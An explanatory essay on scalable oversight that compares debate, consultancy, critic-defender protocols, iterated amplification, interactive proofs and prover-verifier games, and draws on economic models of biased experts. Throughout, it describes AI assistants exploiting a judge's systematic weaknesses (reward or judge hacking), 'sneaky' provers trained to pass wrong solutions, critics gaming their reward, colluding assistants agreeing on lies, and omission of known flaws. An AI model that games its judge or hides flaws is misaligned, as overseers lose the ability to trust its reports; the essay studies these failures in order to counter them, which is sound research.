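# Opposed AI assistants or one trusted assistant: how a weaker judge can oversee stronger systems

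## Judging work that one cannot check alone

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers usually model the supervisor as a judge, a person or weaker AI model that must decide whether an answer is right. The judge gets help from an assistant, usually a more capable AI system. The judge can rely on one assistant that there is independent reason to trust, or set two assistants against each other without trusting either. Researchers have studied opposed assistants since 2018, mostly under the name "debate".

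A case slightly expanded from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows why a judge may need such help. An AI system has written a proof thousands of pages long, and a reviewer must accept or reject it. She has basic training in mathematics, but many of the steps belong to category theory, a branch she has never studied. Most supervision is easier. A person can demonstrate some tasks herself, and she can recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip, even if she cannot demonstrate them. The reviewer can neither write the proof herself nor tell whether it is correct. A flaw may be too subtle for her to notice, and if somebody points one out, the objection may have a flaw of its own that she also misses.

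### Three kinds of help

One assistant can read the proof and report on its steps to the reviewer, who sees both the proof and the report. She is using a trusted assistant if she accepts the report because she has evidence from outside it that the assistant is honest and competent, for instance the assistant's record on proofs that mathematicians have already settled. The assistant need not gain or lose anything by her verdict. The weakness of this arrangement is that she has to take on faith everything in the report about steps she cannot check herself.

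The reviewer's situation changes once the assistant is rewarded for convincing her. In consultancy, one assistant argues to the judge for one answer and has no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used assigned consultancy, in which chance decides which of two answers the consultant must defend, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy as its baseline, in which the assistant produces its own answer and then argues for it. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison because the consultant does not have to defend an answer it would not endorse. In the reviewer's case, the system that wrote the proof would explain its own work to her. The explanation may be clear, but no other party has a reason to contradict it.

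Debate supplies that other party. Two assistants argue for opposing answers, and each earns a reward when the judge sides with it. Under the rules that Irving and his co-authors proposed, both assistants see the question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other side's loss. These rules let each assistant choose its answer, even the same answer as its opponent, whereas many later experiments assign the sides. Michael and colleagues used a finer reward than a win or a loss, scoring each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to its answer. If the reviewer ends 80% confident that the proof is sound, the assistant that argued for soundness scores about −0.32 and its opponent about −2.32. The scores do not add up to a constant, but one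 can rise only if the other falls.

On the proof, a debate might go like this. One assistant claims that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The reviewer understands neither statement, so the exchange goes on until the two sides disagree about something very small. In the example that Irving and colleagues give, it comes down to four statements:

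1. Any free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Both assistants accept the first three statements, and the one attacking the proof denies the fourth. The reviewer does not know what a functor is, but she can see that the fourth statement follows from the other three, so she rules in favor of the proof. The attacker cannot switch to another lemma, because it committed at the start to where the first mistake was.

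She accepted, without checking, the three statements on which the assistants agreed. She also assumed that the attacker would have found and named any real mistake elsewhere in the proof, and that she could judge an inference full of words she does not understand. The paper expresses unease about this last assumption.

In the third arrangement, one assistant, the defender, gives an answer and defends it, while another, the critic, looks for flaws in it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues built a version for mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The defender writes a solution, the critic reads it and writes a short critique, and in a longer variant the defender may reply. The judge, a weaker language model, sees the problem and these texts, but not either assistant's private reasoning. It votes eight times on whether the defender's final answer is right.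 The defender's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes out of eight give the defender 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the critic decides whether to agree or disagree with the answer, and when it agrees, the two assistants win or lose together. This makes the critic more like a second checker, but the reviewer may be tempted to treat its opinion as one more expert report and simply repeat it. Elasky and colleagues want judges to treat a critique as a claim to verify. When the critic writes that a lemma fails for the empty set, the reviewer should test the lemma on the empty set. If the critic reports no flaw, that is evidence for the proof only to the extent that the reviewer can assume the critic would have found a flaw and gained by reporting it.

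Debate and the critic-defender arrangement are nearly the same when the verdict is simply "sound" or "flawed". The difference is that a defender argues for a proof it wrote itself, while two debaters can argue over a proof that neither of them wrote. Rewarding a defender for winning therefore also rewards the way it wrote the proof.

### What it means to trust an assistant

Philosophers studied the reviewer's problem long before AI researchers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, somebody who accepts a statement without checking it depends on the speaker's "reliability and sincerity". A speaker can have one without the other. A sincere assistant may pass Lemma 23.8 because it does not know enough category theory to see the mistake, while a very able but insincere one may see the mistake and leave it out of its report. The reviewer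 cannot tell the two reports apart, and a remedy for one failure can do nothing for the other. Giving an assistant more knowledge, for example, does not make it more honest and may make it better at hiding what it knows.

A judge who trusts an AI assistant may be trusting that it is honest, that it is competent, or that it will stay both as training continues. She would seldom have to consider the third with a human colleague. An assistant that was honest and competent when tested may lose either quality if developers keep training it and reward it whenever the judge is satisfied. An instruction to be honest may not prevent this. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions, yet it learned to attack nearly everything, as its reward encouraged it to do.

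Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts is more credible. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two options. The layperson can try to assess the issue herself, or she can try to assess the reliability of the people who testify. Goldman and his successors chose the second, because the experts are assumed to know far more about the issue than she does. Relying on a trusted assistant is a version of this option, with tests and track records used instead of diplomas. Debate tries to make the first option workable. The reviewer assesses the issue herself, but only the last small piece of it, after two opponents have found the piece on which everything else depends.

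If that works, she needs none of the three kinds of trust in any one assistant. This is a strong claim, which theory and experiment have to test. A dishonest or incompetent assistant would face an opponent that gains by exposing its lies or errors. Training assistants to please the judge would also do no harm, provided that the only dependable way to please her was to say things the opponent could not refute. She would still have to trust the contest and her own ability to judge the arguments it produces.

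### Why the verdict counts twice

So far the reviewer's verdict has determined only whether one proof is accepted. Most of this research also uses such verdicts to train the assistants by reinforcement learning. The assistant makes several attempts at a problem, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's internal parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. When people supply the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people's time is expensive, a second model usually learns to predict their scores and replaces them as the judge. When a language model does the judging, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

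If the reviewer accepts a proof with a hidden gap, a false theorem goes into circulation, and the system that wrote the proof becomes slightly more likely to leave similar gaps. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But where a critic earns 1 − *r*, wrong rejections do harm too, because they reward the critic for objections that should have failed.

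The alignment team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects a judge's random errors to cancel out during training and worries more about systematic ones. Suppose that the reviewer tends to accept any step that begins "it is well known that". The system can benefit from this without planning to. Some of its attempts will contain the phrase, those attempts will score better, and after enough rounds of training the phrase will appear wherever the proof is weak. This is judge exploitation, which means winning the judge's approval through her weaknesses rather than by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls it judge hacking, and it is one form of reward hacking. Michael and colleagues warn that if human scorers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models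 merely to sound truthful. Their assigned consultancy makes this danger explicit by deliberately staging, half the time, the dishonest advocacy that RLHF might produce by accident.

The reviewer would find it hard to notice any of this, since she sees only that the proofs are getting more convincing. Researchers can detect judge exploitation in experiments because they can compare the verdicts with the right answers, but scalable oversight is meant for cases with no answer key. Improving the judge may not be enough. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that where verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, a larger or more varied set of judges does not restore trustworthy supervision of a single unopposed system. It leaves debate aside as a separate mechanism, because an opponent can expose the error.

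In debate, the same kind of training usually uses self-play, in which one model argues for the proof in some rounds and against it in others, and is trained on the verdicts in both roles. People need not judge every round. In the scheme of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters use what they already know of human judgment to predict how a person would rule, and people rule only on the few points that the judging procedure refers to them. The number of human judgments can then stay fixed while the arguments grow very long.

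Irving and colleagues remark that once training is over, the assistants need only state their answers, without debating. The reviewer would then be reading a proof from a system with no opponent present, and relying on behaviour it learned when it had one. UK AISI does not assume that this behaviour will last. Its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, has the debates and the retraining continue throughout deployment.

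### Where debate came from, and what it needs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI while trying to understand amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, the person combines the answers, and the system trains on the result. In debate, an opponent's choice of what to attack replaces the person's choice of sub-questions. They modeled debate on the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but she can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends, when she can count the score.

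Whether debate works then depends on whether arguments resemble Go in this respect. The 2018 paper's central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as something to establish by experiment for each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published a few months later, asks whether the claim holds for statements that are not easy to check against facts. Irving and colleagues had also considered rewarding both assistants for behaving honestly. They rejected this design because nobody can define honesty for the judge in advance, and two assistants with a common interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

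The judge, whether a human or a model that imitates human input, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually reach the judge, which UK AISI lists as a separate assumption. Opposition also requires three other conditions. First, there must be an honest equilibrium, a state of the game in which arguing for the truth is each assistant's best strategy given what the other does. No such equilibrium exists if an assistant can win with an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Second, the assistants must be close in capability, since a much stronger one may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Third, the assistants must not have strongly correlated errors, which are mistakes that both make on the same questions more often than expected by chance given their accuracies, because neither will dispute a step that both wrongly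 believe. Self-play matches the assistants in strength with almost no extra effort, but a model that argues with itself is likely to have the same blind spots on both sides.

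## What it takes to rely on one assistant

None of those conditions would matter if the reviewer could rely on a single assistant. She would need either a reason to trust it or a way to check its answer without trusting it. Apart from a good record, the main possible reasons for trust are that the assistant learned, step by step, from a source she already trusted, or that it is too weak to deceive her.

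### Trust passed from one model to the next

Iterated amplification, the idea from which debate grew, works step by step. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert H splits each question into parts, and copies of a model X answer them. X then learns to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together.

At first X answers at random, so the team gets right only what H can answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X. X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. The argument for trusting X is an induction whose base case is H's own judgment. The induction step is that if X is reliable on the subquestions, and H chooses them and combines their answers well, then the team's answers are reliable, and so is a new version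 of X that copies them faithfully.

Training also gives the copies little incentive to mislead H, because each learns only to answer the question it is given, whereas a debater answers subquestions to defend its side. But Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, developers would derive a reward from the team's answers and train X to maximise it. X would then gain from anything the reward wrongly favours, which would bring back the problem of judge exploitation.

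Copying errors are the other weak point, because even small ones compound. In one of the paper's test tasks, X must say where an item ends up after the same reshuffling is applied up to 63 times. The team splits the work in half, so 32 applications become 16 applications followed by another 16 on the result. It can do two or three applications without X's help, but every higher level needs two correct answers from the level below. Suppose that X miscopies 1% of the team's answers at each level, that these mistakes are independent, and that any mistake spoils the result. If *a*ₙ is X's accuracy at level *n*, then *a*₁ = 0.99 and *a*ₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × *a*ₙ².

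| Level | Applications of the reshuffling | Accuracy of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 93.2% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 86.0% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 73.2% |

In the calculation, an error rate of 1% per round grows to 27% after five rounds. In the experiments, the loss from one level to the next was slight, and X learned all five test tasks almost as fast as it did from correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm played the part of H and always split the questions correctly, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split real questions well, as the authors acknowledge. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that don't come from copying, such as a false belief about category theory that H holds and X copies perfectly in every round.

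Finally, X learns the team's answers but may reach them by a completely different method. The reviewer's reasons for trusting the team's method then do not automatically apply to X, especially on questions unlike those in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an added safeguard, in which the team oversees the model whenever the target it is meant to imitate changes. Since the team consists of a person and that same model, it could easily miss a fault that the model cannot recognise.

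### A model too weak to deceive

The reviewer could instead choose an older or smaller model, reasoning that it could not mislead her even if it tried. Google DeepMind made a related argument in 2025 about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company claimed that a model with bad aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

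Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found the first claim unproven. They pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and to a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In each case, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. The reviewers also noted that an argument from inability can become outdated, because developers are working to build many of the abilities it depends on the AI lacking.

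DeepMind was concerned with severe harm from a model used inside a company. An assistant needs much less skill to mislead a judge than to cause that kind of harm, since it only has to leave a flaw out of its report.

A weak assistant also overlooks more errors unintentionally. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions. The stronger the model that wrote a solution, the less often the judges caught its errors, and they accepted correct solutions only slightly more often. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too, but the relation was roughly linear only on problems of medium difficulty. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one helped little when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or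 very hard. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and none of the solvers was trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system writing the proofs is right nine times in ten, and that the reviewer's assistant passes 95% of the correct proofs. If the assistant catches 90% of the wrong ones, a proof it approves has about a 1% chance of being wrong, down from 10%. If it catches only 30%, the chance is still 7.6%, so the reviewer learns little from its approval, even if the assistant is perfectly sincere. As the proof-writing system improves, she needs a stronger assistant to keep up, and she can no longer trust that assistant on the grounds that it is weak.

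### Checking an answer without trusting its source

Some answers come with a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check, regardless of who produced it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. An assistant that claims the formula can be made true gives the judge a set of values, and the judge substitutes them to check the claim. This check is quick, even though finding the values may take an extremely long time. The opposite claim, that no set of values works, is harder to support because there is no known kind of certificate for it that is always short.

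An interactive proof, in which the judge questions the assistant and chooses some of the questions at random, can also settle that claim. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved that a judge with limited computing time can check the answer to any such problem by questioning one assistant, even if that assistant is all-powerful and entirely untrustworthy. A truthful assistant can convince the judge of a correct answer, and no assistant can convince the judge of a wrong one except with small probability.

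The core of the method is easiest to see for the claim that exactly *K* sets of true/false values make a formula true, where *K* = 0 means that none does. The judge writes true as 1 and false as 0, then rewrites the formula as a polynomial *g* that equals 1 for sets of values that make the formula true and 0 for the others. The claim becomes that the values of *g* over all sets of 0s and 1s add up to *K*. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

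1. The assistant sends a polynomial *g*₁ in one variable, which it claims is this sum with the first variable left open. The judge checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *K*.
2. The judge picks a random number *r* for the first variable. The assistant must now defend the value *g*₁(*r*) in the same way, with the second variable left open.
3. Once every variable has a random number, only a single value of *g* is in question, and the judge computes it from the formula.

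If *K* is wrong, the assistant can pass the first check only by sending a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree in at most three places, so if *r* can take a million values, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one at *r* is at most three in a million. If the values differ, the assistant must defend a new false value at the next variable, and this repeats until the judge does the last calculation. With 100 variables, the chance that a false claim passes every check is at most 300 in a million.

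This only works because *g* has a value when a variable is 5,417, which is neither true nor false. In an ordinary argument, the reviewer can say whether a step follows from its premises, but her judgment is not defined for a premise with a value of 5,417. Theorists represent her judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings are hidden. A result "relativizes" if it still holds no matter which oracle the computation can consult. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that IP = PSPACE does not relativize but the corresponding result for debate does, which led theorists to add a second assistant.

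Chen and colleagues obtain part of the result with only one assistant. No method can do this efficiently for every computation, because sometimes the output depends on every answer from the oracle and the judge would have to check them all. They therefore consider robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false output, the assistant must then misreport more than that fraction. If the fraction is 5%, 90 random checks miss the deception less than 1% of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a billion. The rest of the protocol makes sure that the assistant cannot change its reported answers along the way and that the output follows from them.

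Chen and colleagues think many tasks can be made robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would remove scattered mistakes but not the ones that most people make. They also cover computations whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into this form, and the judge then needs to consult it only once.

A judge that controls the assistant's computer has a further advantage. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge saves the assistant's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks a different question. The assistant doesn't remember the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to fit the first. In a small test on robust computations, with an image classifier as the oracle, the judge consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, while computing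 the largest result directly would have taken about 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the assistant can store notes where rewinding does not erase them.

### Making ordinary answers checkable

Most answers are written in ordinary language, without this kind of structure. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a large model to write solutions that a much smaller judge could check. The model was given school mathematics problems and one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the judge, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced the judge. They then retrained the judge on solutions from earlier rounds and repeated the process. The judge saw the two kinds of solution separately, so this was closer to consultancy than to debate.

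When the researchers trained the model only for correct answers, it solved the most problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than before. Under the new training, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. The model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

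The training worked when the judge had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. It failed when the judge had a ten-thousandth. It also failed when the two had equal power, perhaps because the sneaky model could then predict the judge's mistakes. More basically, the rewards depend on knowing which solutions are correct. Nobody has an answer key for the reviewer's proof, so she would have to hope that habits learned on school problems carry over to category theory.

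*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem by any method, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

A person can also question a model that nobody has trained for this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person multiplies these limits over the checks passed so far, accepts the claim once the product is small enough, and rejects it at the first failed check. These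 limits hold however the model adapts its answers, and only checks count as evidence, however fluent the model's explanations are.

The main example is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. If a schedule breaks only one, an organizer who checks one requirement at random will miss the problem 99 times in 100, so *q* is 0.99. If she carries out nine checks in ten correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Over that many checks, she would very probably reject a good schedule by mistake, since her chance of making no mistakes is below 1% after only 50 checks. Checks that catch errors more often need fewer repetitions. To test a claimed product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With assumed figures for human reliability,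 five such tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a correct one at least 91% of the time.

Questioning without such limits is much less dependable. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model freely questions another and decides whether to accept its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same test, accepted 74% of the correct answers but also 37% of the wrong ones.

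### What an opponent would have to add

A judge can sometimes use a single assistant without trusting it, so requiring no trust is not enough to recommend debate. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that debate does require some trust, because it assumes that one of the two assistants is truthful. This is a little unfair, since debate's rewards are meant to encourage truthfulness. But the judge in a debate does depend on the second assistant, whereas methods with one untrusted assistant depend on the question having a suitable structure.

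The reviewer's proof lacks that structure. Mathematicians could translate it into a formal language and let software check every step. She would then need no opponent, though somebody would still have to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the original. Until they translate it, random checks will not help her much, because a proof, unlike a robust computation, can be invalidated by one false lemma. If a proof has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps at random finds the mistake 1% of the time. An opponent that knows where the mistake is can point it out to her.

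The case for using opposed assistants is therefore strongest when an argument is long, written in ordinary language, and can be ruined by a single hidden mistake. An opponent can save the judge thousands of checks if it can find the mistake and its reward gives it a reason to point to that mistake rather than invent another.

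## One biased expert and two opposed ones in economic theory

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a judge can learn from an expert who wants to influence the decision. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of their models make one of two assumptions. Either the expert can withhold information but cannot lie about it, or the expert can say anything without penalty and the judge cannot check it. Economists call the second kind of statement cheap talk. The reviewer's debate contains both kinds of statement. She can work through a counterexample herself, so nobody can fake one, but an assurance that a lemma is standard in category theory is cheap talk to her.

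### One expert whose words cost nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the basic model of cheap talk. Suppose the reviewer controls a budget for repairing the proof. The right share of the budget to spend, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An expert knows θ, but the reviewer does not. She chooses a share *y* and suffers a loss of (*y* − θ)². The expert wants her to spend 0.1 more than θ, so its loss is (*y* − θ − 0.1)². The reviewer knows about this bias.

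She cannot trust exact reports, because the expert would add 0.1 to each. If she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, it would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the expert in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. The theorem is correct, but the original proof contained errors, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs.

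With two intervals, the expert says either "low" or "high", and the boundary between them is some number *a*. On hearing "low", the reviewer spends *a*/2, the middle of the lower interval. On hearing "high", she spends (1 + *a*)/2. If the truth is exactly *a*, the expert must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would also send the preferred one for truths slightly across the boundary. Its ideal share, *a* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two choices:

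*a* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*)/4, which gives *a* = 0.3.

She spends 0.15 or 0.65 of the budget. An interval of width *w* adds *w*³/12 to her expected loss, so the two intervals, of widths 0.3 and 0.7, give a total of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice, she would spend half the budget and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

Giving the expert more messages to choose from would not help. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives the boundaries between *N* intervals, when the expert's bias is *b*, as *a*ₙ = *n*/*N* − 2*n*(*N* − *n*)*b*. With three intervals and a bias of 0.1, the first boundary would be at −0.07, outside the range of possible truths, so the expert can send at most two messages with different meanings. With a bias of 1/40 it could send four, and with a bias of 1/4 or more it could tell her nothing.

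The expert also loses from this. Its expected loss is about 0.041, but would be only 0.01 if it always told the truth and she believed it. It would gain from a binding promise to be honest, but once it knows θ it prefers to exaggerate, and she knows that. Independent reasons to trust an assistant are therefore valuable, because they make precise reports believable that would not be believable from a biased expert.

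These figures describe the best equilibrium for the reviewer. There is always another equilibrium in which the expert's words carry no information and the reviewer ignores them.

### Adding a second expert

Krishna and Morgan then add a second expert. The experts speak publicly, one after the other, and the reviewer knows both biases. Both experts know θ exactly, so the second has no new information, and any benefit must come from how the experts influence each other.

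If both experts want the reviewer to spend too much, the second adds nothing. Krishna and Morgan work through an example in which one expert has a bias of 1/40 and the other a bias of 1/9. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the less biased expert and 0.0332 if she consults only the more biased one. If neither expert knew about the other, she could combine their reports and reduce the loss slightly, to 0.0081. But when each knows that the other will speak, the best four-interval equilibrium that uses advice from both gives a loss of 0.0247, about three times her loss from consulting only the less biased expert.

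The reason is that when two of her possible decisions lie close together, both experts prefer the higher one. The first expert can therefore exaggerate, confident that the second will support the exaggeration. The messages have to be coarser to remove this temptation, and the more biased expert makes the top interval especially wide. The proof covers only equilibria in which a higher true value never leads to a lower decision, and Krishna and Morgan show that other equilibria exist.

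The order of speaking matters too. If both experts reported at the same time, she could adopt the lower of the two figures. Neither expert could then raise her decision alone, so neither would gain by lying. Krishna and Morgan warn that this full revelation disappears if the experts observe θ with even a tiny error.

An opposed expert changes the result. Let the expert with the bias of 0.1 speak second, and let the first expert want her to spend less than she should, by any amount. The reviewer adopts the first expert's figure unless the second names one at least 0.2 higher, in which case she adopts the second's. Take a truth of 0.5:

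1. If the first expert reports 0.5, the second would ideally like 0.6. It can overrule the first only with 0.7 or more, which is no closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is, so it agrees.
2. If the first expert understates the truth and reports 0.45, the second can now overrule it with 0.65. This is closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is, so it objects.
3. The reviewer then spends 0.65. The first expert wanted less than 0.5 and has made its position worse by lying, so it reports the truth.

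This works whenever the truth is below 0.8. When the truth is higher, the second expert would need to threaten a figure above 1, which the reviewer would never adopt. She learns only that the truth is between 0.8 and 1, so she spends 0.9.

| Advice | What the reviewer learns | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.083 |
| One expert, bias 0.1 upward | Whether θ is above or below 0.3 | 0.031 |
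| A second expert, bias 0.2 upward | Nothing more | 0.031 |
| A first expert biased downward, then the expert with bias 0.1 upward | θ exactly, if it is below 0.8 | 0.0007 |

The abstract of the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), reports that the remaining gap can close if the experts may also rebut each other. In the example, the gap is at the top of the range because the upward-biased expert has no room there for a threat. If the experts swapped places, the downward-biased one would enforce honesty, and the gap would be at the bottom. This suggests that rebuttal helps by letting the judge use both threats in the same debate.

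However, opposition does not always help. Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if it prefers the decision at its own end of the range whatever the truth is. In the budget example, this means a bias of at least 1/2 in either direction. When both experts are extremists, the judge learns nothing in any equilibrium of the kind they study. They call this the "Crossfire Effect", after an American television show that set partisans against each other. If only one expert is an extremist, the other has to speak second for opposition to help. With biases of −1/2 and 1/3 in that order, the judge learns every truth below 1/3 exactly, but in the reverse order she learns nothing.

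Debaters rewarded for winning are extremists in this sense. An assistant assigned to defend the proof gains whenever the reviewer becomes more confident in it, whether or not it is sound. The logarithmic scoring that Michael and colleagues used has the same property. If all the debaters' statements were cheap talk, the debate would be worthless. Each debater could make the same statements whether the proof was sound or flawed, and a judge who could not check them would respond the same way in both cases. The debaters would therefore be playing the same game in both cases. When one side's gain is the other's loss, each side's chance of winning under best play depends only on the game, so the verdict would be as likely to favour the proof when it is flawed as when it is sound.

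Debate can therefore work only if at least one debater can show the judge something that the same debater could not show if the facts were reversed.

Opposed experts are not the better choice in every economic model. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, the person in charge delegates the task to an expert instead of only hearing advice, and she prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. A second expert can help her even if it is more biased than the first. Krishna and Morgan's result depends on a judge who makes the decision herself and can use each expert's advice against the other.

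### Evidence that nobody can forge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assume instead that the judge can verify whatever an expert shows her. They ask whether competition between interested parties then reveals all the relevant information.

A sophisticated judge may not need competing assistants, because her scepticism can make a single self-interested assistant reveal everything. Suppose an assistant has run ten tests on a program that it wants the judge to approve. It can hide the record of a test but cannot fake one. The judge knows that there were ten tests and assumes that any hidden record shows a failure. If the program passed eight tests, the assistant will show all eight passes, since she would count any pass it hid as a failure. She then correctly concludes that the program failed the other two.

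But this requires her to know what evidence the assistant could have shown and which verdict it wants. If she doesn't know how many tests there were, or doesn't think about what is missing, she may see eight passes and no failures and approve the program. A second assistant that has the same records and wants her to reject the program would show her the two failures, so she would not need to know how many tests there were or work out why the first assistant kept quiet.

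Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two assistants that benefit from approval, for example, would both hide the failures. This finding supports Irving and colleagues' decision to make debate a contest with one winner, even though this makes the debaters extremists. Extreme opposition makes cheap talk useless, but it gives each side the most reason to reveal evidence that the other would hide.

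Partial evidence can be enough for a judge to find the truth. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study several informed speakers who take turns and can prove only some of their claims. Lipman and Seppi look for rules that lead the judge to the truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If she knows only that the speakers want different things from her, they need to be able to prove surprisingly little for her to reach the truth. This is close to the reviewer's situation, where an opponent has to demonstrate only one false step.

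More speakers can leave the judge worse off if showing evidence is burdensome. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider speakers that start with different beliefs about the truth. Each expects evidence from elsewhere to move the judge, on average, towards its own view, so it has less reason to take on the burden of showing its own evidence when it expects others to inform the judge. If hiding or falsifying evidence is burdensome instead, the same reasoning weakens the motive to do so, and under some conditions each speaker's openness encourages the others'. An extra assistant is therefore more likely to help if it finds deception burdensome and disclosure easy.

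### Who should look for the evidence

So far the experts have had their information from the start. In practice somebody has to look for it, and the judge could do this herself or employ an investigator with no stake in the outcome. In politics, the counterpart of a trusted assistant is a public agency. Swank (2000), in *Seeking Information*, discusses policy makers who create such agencies instead of relying on interested parties, because they can then influence the information provider's preferences.

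Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute with one who hears the evidence of the two parties. He found that hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator's own investigation would on average be as informative as theirs. The advantage comes from deciding who has the burden of proof.

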